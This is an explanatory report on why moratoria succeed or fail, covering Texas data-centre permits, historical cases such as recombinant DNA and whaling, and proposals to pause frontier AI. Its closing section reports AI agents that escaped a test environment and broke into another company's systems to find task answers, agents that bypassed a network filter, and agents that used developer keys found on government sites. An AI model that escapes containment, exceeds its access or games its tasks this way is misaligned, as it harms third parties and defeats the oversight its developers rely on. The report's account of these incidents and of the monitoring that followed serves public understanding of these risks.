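If Abbott ordered the halt to win votes, it did not win him enough. Voters who wanted to stop data centres could choose a candidate who promised a longer halt and had not spent a decade courting the industry. Martin and Baddour (2026), in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, attribute the Democratic win partly to anger over data centres, but the size of that effect is unknown. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for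 Congress, but the question combined two issues and did not cover the vote for governor.

Opposition to data centres was widespread. In the same broadcaster's exit polling, 76 per cent of voters nationwide opposed a new one in their community. A University of Houston poll in October found that 79 per cent of likely Texas voters favoured limiting the number that developers could build in the state, though supporting a limit does not necessarily mean supporting a moratorium. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and only the result in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured development. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause.

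New York also elected a governor in November, so Abbott was not the only governor with a reason to please voters. But New York's halt had a fixed term that ran eight months past the election, and ending it early would mean openly breaking a promise. The Texas halt depended on an audit by bodies that answered to the governor, whose office could announce at any time that they had done enough. An opponent of data centres might reasonably have preferred the Texas halt when Abbott announced it, since it had no size threshold or expiry date.

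Hinojosa has so far only pledged her own halt. She has said it would cover "any new permits" and last until the legislature passes protections, so permits that TCEQ issues before she takes office would presumably stand. She can replace Abbott's directives on her first day, choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility regulator, and nominate new commissioners as seats fall vacant. Most bills that legislators pass in the spring will not take effect until September 2027, so a halt meant to protect Texans until then would have to last more than seven months. Since the election she has tried to reassure business, telling television interviewers that she does not hate data centres and wants a partnership that benefits Texans. She may settle for less than a moratorium, though analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's "lame-duck-permitting push" had made an early deal with developers less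 likely, because Democrats would now press her to take a firm stand.

### Money at stake and who pays

Egan values planned data centres at about $1.2 trillion in Texas and $4.73 trillion nationwide, so Texas has about a quarter of the total. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, cites a similar share from CNN. Both totals include projects that nobody will build. The Texas grid could not soon connect five times its record demand, and developers may file requests in several places before choosing one. But developers had already committed some of the money. Kearney and Crooks report that the August halt raised doubts about whether developers would recover hundreds of millions of dollars in grid-connection deposits.

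Residents near a data centre have to live with its noise and turbines, while most people who use its computers live elsewhere and do not know which building serves them. Households may also pay more for electricity if the state lets developers pass on the cost of new power lines. The public subsidises the industry too. Texas cities and counties have given up $1 billion in local taxes in return for minimal job guarantees, according to a November headline in The Gilmer Mirror.

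The burdens of a data centre fall on its neighbours, which helps the supporters of a halt. Neighbours know they would be affected, and they can attend council meetings or vote against a governor. By contrast, most of the public that the European Commission's draft halt on facial recognition would have protected had not heard of the proposal. Developers are well organised too, but the users who would benefit from their data centres have little reason to turn up and defend them.

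### Did the industry defeat the halts?

In Texas, many companies that want to build data centres publicly welcomed the first halt, even though they have an interest in preventing halts. At least 43 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, issued statements supporting Governor Greg Abbott's audit, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026). In Axios's *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026), an executive of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the review could "showcase the good actors" if the state did it properly.

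The companies were probably acting partly out of prudence, since they needed approvals from a state whose governor was demanding cooperation. But large firms also stood to gain from an audit that cleared weaker projects out of a very long queue. One developer, Diode, dropped a data centre in Henderson County after failing to meet Abbott's standards, according to a 7 August release from the Office of the Texas Governor (2026). The firms may also have expected to pass the audit quickly. On 12 August the Office of the Texas Governor (2026) announced only that Google and two other companies "will comply", which does not fully support Egan's claim that the office had certified Google, Meta, OpenAI and others within ten days and that they could proceed. The companies' statements were about the audit, and do not show that they were content with the halt on permits that came seven weeks later.

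The best figures for political spending concern Musk. Mesa, citing *The New York Times*, reports that he spent about $224 million on Texas politics in this election cycle, while Kearney and Crooks, writing earlier, put his support for one candidate at $158 million. About $212 million of the later total went to Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, but the Senate has no say over Texas air permits. Musk also supported Abbott, and SpaceX was among the first to benefit when permits resumed. No public evidence connects the money to the decision, though the sequence looks bad. News reports on the Texas halt do not total the rest of the industry's lobbying spending, so they cannot show that it bought the outcome.

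Industry opposition also does not explain where halts passed. Developers had the same commercial reasons to resist in Seattle and New York as elsewhere, and they lost 40 of the 41 local votes on 3 November. The amount of money at stake might explain why the Texas halt was so brief, since no state had more planned investment to lose, but it does not explain why the halt never began in Maine, which is a small market. New York, unlike Maine, had a governor who wanted a halt. The Texas governor wanted one only while he was a candidate.

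Industry may have more influence over the terms of a halt than over whether a government adopts one. A threshold of 50 megawatts, an exemption for facilities already running, or an end date that officials can declare at will would each greatly benefit a developer. The public accounts of these halts do not show who asked for such terms.

### Halts and oversight

Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, an article for the Brookings Institution, that governments need to hold data centre companies accountable and that a halt does not do this. The outcome in Texas supports their argument. When the permits resumed, TCEQ said it would judge applications "under all applicable state and federal laws", the same laws it had applied before September. Those laws had not been changed to protect household electricity bills or town water supplies. A halt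 can even reduce the pressure for better rules, because a governor who has stopped construction appears to have dealt with the problem.

Supporters of a halt mostly agree that rules matter more than the halt itself. Hinojosa's website says that Texans are protected only "when real laws are passed". The laws she proposes would require developers to use licensed union labour, give up nondisclosure agreements and show that households will not pay more for power or water. She wants a halt to cover the months before such laws exist, since developers who know that stricter rules are coming have every reason to get their permits first. If a state approved ten data centres a month and needed ten months to pass a law and bring it into force, a hundred projects would escape the new rules, and they might run for decades. The chair of the utility regulator had written to Abbott in July asking the legislature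 for more authority over the industry.

A halt can also make oversight easier by giving companies a reason to cooperate. Egan reports that some developers had ignored an earlier state survey of their power and water use. 93 per cent of projects replied to ERCOT's questions on community impacts once their grid connections depended on answering. Those answers may be the most useful result of the Texas halts if officials read them before issuing many more permits.

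Public Citizen thinks the Texas version was too weak to test the idea. It told the House committee in August that a "true moratorium" would suspend all construction, land purchases, rezoning, environmental permits, tax breaks and grid connections at once. Such a halt would leave few gaps, but it would also stop projects already under construction and give many more people a reason to challenge it in court. Some of what Public Citizen wants does not require a moratorium. For example, 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, already support a bill to repeal the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres.

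## Moratoria that did take effect, and what set them apart

In July 1974, eleven scientists with no legal power over anyone asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment, and there is no record that anybody refused. The governor of Texas could give orders to the agency that issues permits, yet his halt on permits lasted only 53 days. Successful moratoria like the one in 1974 can be used to test explanations of why others failed. If the successful ones also had vague end dates or strong opponents, those features alone don't explain the failures.

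### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack feared that such bacteria might spread the virus's genes to people. He called her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, who was indignant but dropped the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer simplified gene splicing so much that, Berg said, it was "possible for anybody to do anything". According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began calling Berg for materials, and he found when he asked that they had not thought about the dangers of what they planned.

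Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy gave the job to a committee under Berg, which published its letter in July 1974. Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, were among the signatories. They asked scientists to defer experiments that would join self-copying DNA to genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or to DNA from animal viruses. Other work could continue. The halt would last until scientists had assessed the hazards or learned to contain them. The committee also promised an international meeting in early 1975, which Watson had suggested, partly to keep the delay short.

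Some researchers stopped even though they thought the danger was too small to justify it. Cook-Deegan knew of no violations during the voluntary phase. Herzog and Parson believe researchers were worried about the risks but also wanted to act before outsiders imposed clumsier restrictions.

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar in February 1975. They were close to deadlock when, on the last evening, several lawyers told them that they could be personally liable for an accident. This "put the fear of God into the audience", Berg recalled. The organisers worked late into the night, and in the morning they proposed replacing the moratorium with graded containment, matching the precautions to the estimated risk. Their plan had four levels, with putting frog genes into a bacterium near the bottom and putting cancer genes into a human virus near the top. Each higher level required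 a more secure laboratory, and scientists were also to develop weakened bacteria that would die outside it. Experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens stayed on hold, as did those using more than ten litres of culture. Nearly everyone accepted the plan, but according to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

Within a day, an NIH advisory committee adopted the plan as interim rules for federally funded research, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Most biotechnology companies followed them voluntarily, hoping to avoid stricter laws. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none became law. Harvard wanted to build a secure genetics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council voted for its own three-month halt in the summer of 1976 and did not lift it until early 1977.

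NIH had chosen guidelines over regulations so that it could change them quickly. It began changing them within months, as evidence grew that the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the risk. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on research.

Cook-Deegan describes two breaches of the guidelines. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They had misunderstood the rules, and the certified carrier they then had to switch to was less safe. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, and he lost his chairmanship and several grants as a result. Scientists seem to have found it easier to obey a seven-month halt than rules that lasted for years while the rewards grew.

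The moratorium did what its proposers wanted, but nobody can tell how much protection it gave, because the dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed. She also gives a hypothetical example in which organisms escape from a laboratory once a month. Precautions that halved the chance of escape would halve the harm from a stomach bug, but would delay the escape of a germ capable of destroying civilisation by only about a month.

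### Studying a risk without taking it

Guttinger attributes the success to a separation between studying recombinant DNA and using it. Scientists first contained the organisms, and could then do risky experiments behind that barrier to find out how large the risks were. He compares this with the rule against using electronic devices during take-off. Aircraft makers tested for interference on the ground, in planes without passengers, so nobody had to risk a crash to learn whether the rule was necessary. He is confident that the containment worked, but says "we don't know (yet)" whether the experiments inside it answered the safety question, since critics think studies of modified organisms have been too limited.

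Containment is simple in human germline editing, because an embryo that nobody implants cannot pass on its DNA. Researchers can use such embryos to check whether the editing tool cuts in the right place, but not whether a correctly placed edit will harm the person in childhood or adulthood. Tests on mice give only a first indication, and new medical treatments need human trials even after animal tests. Growing embryos beyond the usual 14 days would reveal more, but not the effects later in life. To find those, researchers would have to implant an edited embryo and follow the resulting person's health, and the moratorium forbids implantation. Researchers who worked with bacteria could also discard as many as they liked, whereas a human embryo may become the person the moratorium is meant to protect.

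Gene drives and solar geoengineering have a similar problem, but the lack of separation does not explain the other failures. Officials could have tested facial recognition on volunteers, and people can tell that a gas turbine is noisy without an experiment. Guttinger's argument explains why some moratoria are hard to end safely, but that difficulty affects whether people adopt a moratorium only if they think that far ahead.

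### Radioactive waste, Antarctic minerals and nuclear tests

Countries began dumping radioactive waste at sea in the 1940s. The London Convention, a 1972 treaty, banned dumping the most radioactive kinds, and in 1978 Greenpeace began a campaign against dumping the rest. In 1983 the parties to the convention adopted a voluntary moratorium until experts could report in 1985. The experts reached no conclusion about the risks, so the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely. Herzog and Parson write that the United Kingdom planned to continue dumping but had to stop when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The Soviet Union routinely dumped waste without admitting it, and in October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan.

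The next month the parties banned all radioactive dumping, with five abstentions and no votes against. Public pressure had made dumping unattractive even to governments that thought it safe, and Russia changed its plans after Japan promised to help build a processing plant. Science did not settle the matter, since a second group of experts had found no evidence of significant harm.

A moratorium on mining in Antarctica outlasted the treaty that governments had written to replace it. In the 1970s they agreed to hold off mining while they negotiated a treaty to regulate it. They adopted that treaty unanimously in 1988, but it needed ratification by every original party to the Antarctic Treaty. Environmental groups campaigned against it, and in 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify. In 1991 governments adopted a new moratorium, which allows scientific research and may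 be reviewed after fifty years. The United States wanted to keep mining possible and obtained a withdrawal clause. If a proposed amendment to permit mining has not come into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years after that.

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated. They resumed in 1961 when the talks stalled, but still agreed on a partial test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union announced another halt in 1991, and France followed in 1992. The US Congress then approved a one-year halt, which President Clinton extended until a full test-ban treaty could take effect. That treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs. France tested again in 1995 and stopped after international protests. Herzog and Parson's account ends in early 2016, when North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state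 without a moratorium. They credit the national halts with creating a norm against testing. Governments also had less need to test by then, because they could check that their weapons worked in other ways.

### Temporary halts that become permanent

The suspicion that a temporary halt will never end has some historical support. In eight of Herzog and Parson's twelve cases, some form of the halt was still in place in early 2016 or had become a ban. Not everyone objects when a halt lasts. One of the eight, a halt on new territorial claims in Antarctica, has kept the peace there since 1959. In the other four cases, the activity later resumed: recombinant DNA research, drilling in a disputed part of the Gulf of Mexico, approvals of modified crops in the European Union, and gain-of-function research, which the US government has since restricted again.

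When the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits to zero in 1982, it promised to reassess them after a scientific report in 1990. Its scientists then reported that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably, but the members kept the moratorium, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned.

A halt can also persist because the body that could end it disappears. In 1974 Congress stopped research on living fetuses until a commission gave its advice, which was due within four months. The government adopted the commission's rules in 1975, but some projects needed approval from an ethics board, and that board lost its funding in 1980. Those projects then could not get federal money, although Congress did not vote for a new halt until 1985.

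In 1985 NIH's recombinant DNA committee wrote that it "will not at present entertain proposals for germ line alteration". Cook-Deegan praised the wording in 1997 because the committee could change its mind by announcing a new policy, while Germany would have had to amend its criminal law. But *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that NIH's director still cited the sentence in 2015, and that the committee was gone by the end of 2019, with no comparable public body to replace it.

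In *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017) argue that the budget rider on edited embryos, which President Obama signed in December 2015, cut short a national conversation about whether the science was acceptable. A year later, Spivak and colleagues extended this criticism to other bans and pauses in the reproductive sciences, which lawmakers had often adopted instead of continued dialogue or time-limited oversight. Hurlbut, by contrast, credits the rider with giving people time for that conversation. Both views could be right, since scholars kept debating while Congress renewed the rider every year and had little need to join in.

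A moratorium with an end date is harder to forget. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws, lists Israel, New Zealand and Russia among the countries that set a time limit. The limit in Israel's 1999 law was five years. But governments can extend a deadline. In 1994, trade negotiators suspended one type of complaint about intellectual property for five years, and governments were still extending the suspension in December 2015.

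Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent can matter more to a researcher than its planned length. Suppose a researcher with thirty years of work ahead faces a two-year halt that has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent. The expected loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 years, and 3 of those years come from the chance of permanence. Cook-Deegan compares researchers to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would object to "a permanent governor on the engine", a device that limits its speed.

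This fear probably affected the fight over human cloning. In 1997 American scientific societies adopted voluntary five-year moratoria, and the biotechnology industry's main association announced a halt too. But when senators proposed a bill to criminalise creating any human embryo by cloning, drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against it, and a filibuster blocked it. The bill was much broader than the voluntary halts, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of permanence mattered. The American exit clause for Antarctica is clearer evidence, because the United States accepted the halt on mining but insisted on a way to end it.

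Herzog and Parson note that some campaigners accept a temporary halt because they expect to make it permanent later. Whalers and the countries that dumped waste would have been right to suspect this motive.

### Fourteen cases and six factors

The table compares seven proposals that failed or collapsed with seven moratoria that took effect. Established users or investors should make a halt less likely, and a "yes" in any of the other five factor columns should make it more likely. "Partly" under "Body with power" means the body could propose or agree to a halt but could not force everyone covered to comply.

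| Case | Result | Clear scope | Body with power | Practitioners in favour | Established users or investors | Credible ending | Hard for a few to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, EU draft, 2019 | Officials dropped it | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gene drives, UN, 2016 | Milder text | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Gene drives, IUCN, 2025 | Members voted it down | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
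| Solar geoengineering, non-use call, 2024 | No decision | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Heritable genome editing, 2019 | No government pledges | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Data centres, Maine, 2026 | Governor vetoed it | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Data centre permits, Texas, 2026 | Ended after 53 days | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Graded rules replaced it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
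| Commercial whaling, 1982 | In place in early 2016 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Radioactive dumping, 1983 | Became a ban | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | In place in early 2016 | Yes | Yes | Nobody was mining | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear tests, 1991–92 | Mostly in place in early 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Review system replaced it | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
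| Data centres, New York, 2026 | In force | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven moratoria that took effect had a clear scope, but so did four of the seven that failed. A scope can be clear but too broad, as in the 2016 call for a moratorium on gene drives, which plainly included laboratory studies and so gave researchers good reason to oppose it. Exceptions also matter. Japan went on killing thousands of whales after the whaling moratorium took effect, at first because it had formally objected and later under an exception for research.

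The power to impose a moratorium is neither necessary nor sufficient for one to take effect. The governors of Maine and Texas could impose a halt, and both halts failed. Berg's committee had no such power, yet most scientists held back after its 1974 letter. Most also held back after the 2019 call on heritable genome editing, which Berg also signed, but that group needed pledges from governments, while the 1974 letter only asked the people doing the experiments to stop. A group without authority may do better to ask for something that its own members and colleagues can do.

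Whalers, the countries that dumped waste and New York's developers did not want to stop, but all three halts took effect. Practitioners' support seems to affect whether a halt is obeyed more than whether it is adopted. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Russia kept dumping waste until the ban. A halt that practitioners control can also fail to reassure outsiders. When influenza researchers paused their bird flu experiments in 2012, a critic in *Nature* accused many of them of "an academic exercise of self-justification". Public concern grew, and the federal pause of 2014 covered more viruses.

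The results for users and investors are the opposite of what one would expect. Four of the seven moratoria that took effect faced established users, compared with two of the failures, or three if Maine counts. People may not demand a halt until an activity is large enough to bother them. Some users were also losing interest. Demand for whale products was falling, and the United States had stopped dumping waste in 1970 because there was a cheaper way to get rid of it. New York is an exception, because its halt applies to a fast-growing industry.

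All seven moratoria that took effect included some provision for ending them, though three of these provisions were weak. The American halt on nuclear tests was to end with a test-ban treaty that has never come into force, and the reviews of whaling and dumping did not lead to a resumption. Such a provision can evidently help a proposal pass even if nobody keeps to it later, but each broken promise may make the next one harder to believe. The proposed European moratorium on facial recognition had a fixed term, but officials still removed it from the draft.

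After scope, the decision rule best distinguishes the moratoria that took effect from those that failed. Five of the seven that took effect were hard for a few opponents to block, compared with two of those that failed. The whaling moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes cast and passed by 25 to 7, after anti-whaling states had joined the commission. It would have failed if two of the 25 had voted against it.

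A unanimity rule does not explain the defeat of the gene drive moratorium in 2025, which needed only simple majorities. In Antarctica, the need for unanimity helped the halt, because Australia and France could stop the treaty that would have allowed mining. The European halt on modified crops worked in the same way. New crops needed approval from a large majority of governments, so twelve governments were enough to create a moratorium when they announced in 1999 that they would suspend approvals. Rules that let a few block a decision preserve the status quo, so they help the opponents of an activity that still needs permission and the supporters of one that is already allowed.

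### How far the comparison can be trusted

Fourteen cases are too few to test six factors. Even if each factor were rated only yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table could contain at most 14 of them. The rater also knew how each case turned out, and may have judged an ending credible because it later came about.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Herzog and Parson picked moratoria that had attracted major debate and an adequate scholarly literature, so halts that began and ended quietly are missing. They chose each failed case to illustrate a particular way of failing, so they were bound to find a weakness in it.

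The factors also tend to occur together. A new technology often has few investors and a small community of practitioners who know one another, and its risky uses are easy to list. Recombinant DNA had all these advantages in 1974, as well as a date for a meeting, so the moratorium's success cannot show which mattered most. Data centres in Maine and New York are easier to compare, since the clearest difference was what each governor wanted. But New York is also a much larger state, and the two governors may have faced different pressures.

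## Proposals to pause frontier AI and how far each has got

Between March 2023 and September 2026, campaigners and legislators made three prominent proposals to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. None has taken effect. The halts that did happen were short. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, imposed the two best-documented ones on itself. It stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and stopped training and testing its most capable models for up to 11 days that September.

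### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

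The proposed pause was a risk-management moratorium, since the labs were to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. Its scope was vague, because the signatories did not say how to measure a model's power, and a lab cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it. The pause was to last at least six months, but the signatories did not say when a longer one would end.

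No lab adopted the pause and no government imposed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it was following its own schedule, not the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Within a year of the letter, Google and Anthropic had both released models that they presented as better than GPT-4. Unlike the biologists who asked colleagues to postpone a few experiments in 1974, the 2023 signatories wanted rival companies to delay their next product.

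### The superintelligence statement of 2025

The same institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They wanted it to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, also signed.

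The proposed prohibition is a moratorium because it could end. It would restrict labs less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since they could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. But a lab might not know that it was about to cross that line. The proposal also did not specify who should adopt the prohibition or who would decide that scientists and the public were satisfied. The calls to halt heritable genome editing until there was a societal consensus had the same gap.

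No government adopted the prohibition. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quoted both texts in the findings of a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the commerce committee. Sanders then turned to AI development itself.

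### From company pledges to a bill

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those models outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development under similar conditions. *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sanders wrote to the heads of all three companies in August 2026, asking them to "stand by your words". He added that senators would act if they did not.

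On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour their pledges. This accusation leaves out or discounts OpenAI's halt in August. The sponsors unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less powerful systems.

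The sponsors seem to have narrowed the ban between their first summary and the bill they unveiled. In the summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This arguably described products already on sale by then. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that under the bill as unveiled, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence. People could still argue about whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best specialists.

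A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it is harder to apply because nobody can safely test for it directly. The regulator would have to rely on partial evidence, such as a model's skill at hacking.

The bill goes further still, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the regulator to watch. The difference matters because a strict ban on any system able to deceive people could cover most chatbots.

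### The pause and how it would end

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, which GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023. It would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

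This ending is more definite than the one in the 2025 statement because it requires a named body to do specific things. But it depends heavily on the president. Large government departments nearly always have vacancies, so a president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. One who disliked the pause could appoint people quickly and have them write lenient rules. Congress would also have to create the department and fund it before anyone could begin hiring.

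Under the bill, an individual who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would apply only in the United States, but it would direct the government to use export controls and seek international agreements against superintelligence.

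Some of the people whose work the ban would stop support it. AP's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support is evidence of worry inside the companies, but it doesn't show how common that worry is, and neither man can commit his employer.

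AI safety campaigners were divided over the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Legislators also had a milder option, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary guidelines, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

### After the November elections

AP judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1" (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

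Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The moratorium approach has critics on the sponsors' own side too. In March the Democratic senator Mark Warner called it "idiocy", because it "simply means China's going to move quicker".

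### OpenAI's two halts

The first halt followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. More than a thousand agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

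On 7 August, OpenAI also said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had critical hacking abilities, and that it was slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's caution to the breach and the evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company halted some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It also announced more secure research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

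The suspicion about Astra was correct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. The halt gave OpenAI time to prepare a dangerous product for sale, which is a legitimate use of a pause but not what most supporters of a moratorium have in mind.

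The second halt began on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that run. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

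The public learned of this on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case, they had found and used developer keys for a Department of Education data service. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the pause in the context of these incidents. OpenAI attributes the pause to the network gap, and the government incidents may have influenced only the timing of the announcement.

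OpenAI resumed training in offline environments on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The broad halt may have been slightly shorter than 11 days, since OpenAI stopped the affected run before the others. It did not plan to restart the affected run. ChatGPT kept working throughout.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal model use that involved tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same day, also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

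### A company's halt and a general one

| Halt | What stops | Who adopts it | Who must stop | What ends it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Labs, or governments if labs do not | All labs | Nothing specified beyond a six-month minimum | Nobody adopted it |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Everyone | Scientific consensus and strong public support | No government adopted it |
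| Sanders and Casar's pause | Work on systems above a computing threshold | Congress and the president | Developers in the United States | New department is staffed and has set rules | No vote |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Congress and the president | Developers in the United States | Nothing; it is permanent | No vote |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks pass | Over |
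| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Repair and further security tests | Over since 1 October |

OpenAI could act within days because it needed nobody's agreement and controlled every computer involved. It could also describe the problem exactly, and "fix this gap and test the repair" is a far clearer condition than "broad scientific consensus". But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when the condition was met, as Governor Abbott's office did when it ended the Texas halt on data centre permits.

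A company's own halt also doesn't stop its rivals. The Chinese newspaper says that Anthropic, after escapes during its own tests, suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, but there is no sign that the two companies coordinated. A developer that stops alone for 11 days loses little, but one that stops alone for a year may lose customers and researchers to competitors, and the technology will advance anyway.

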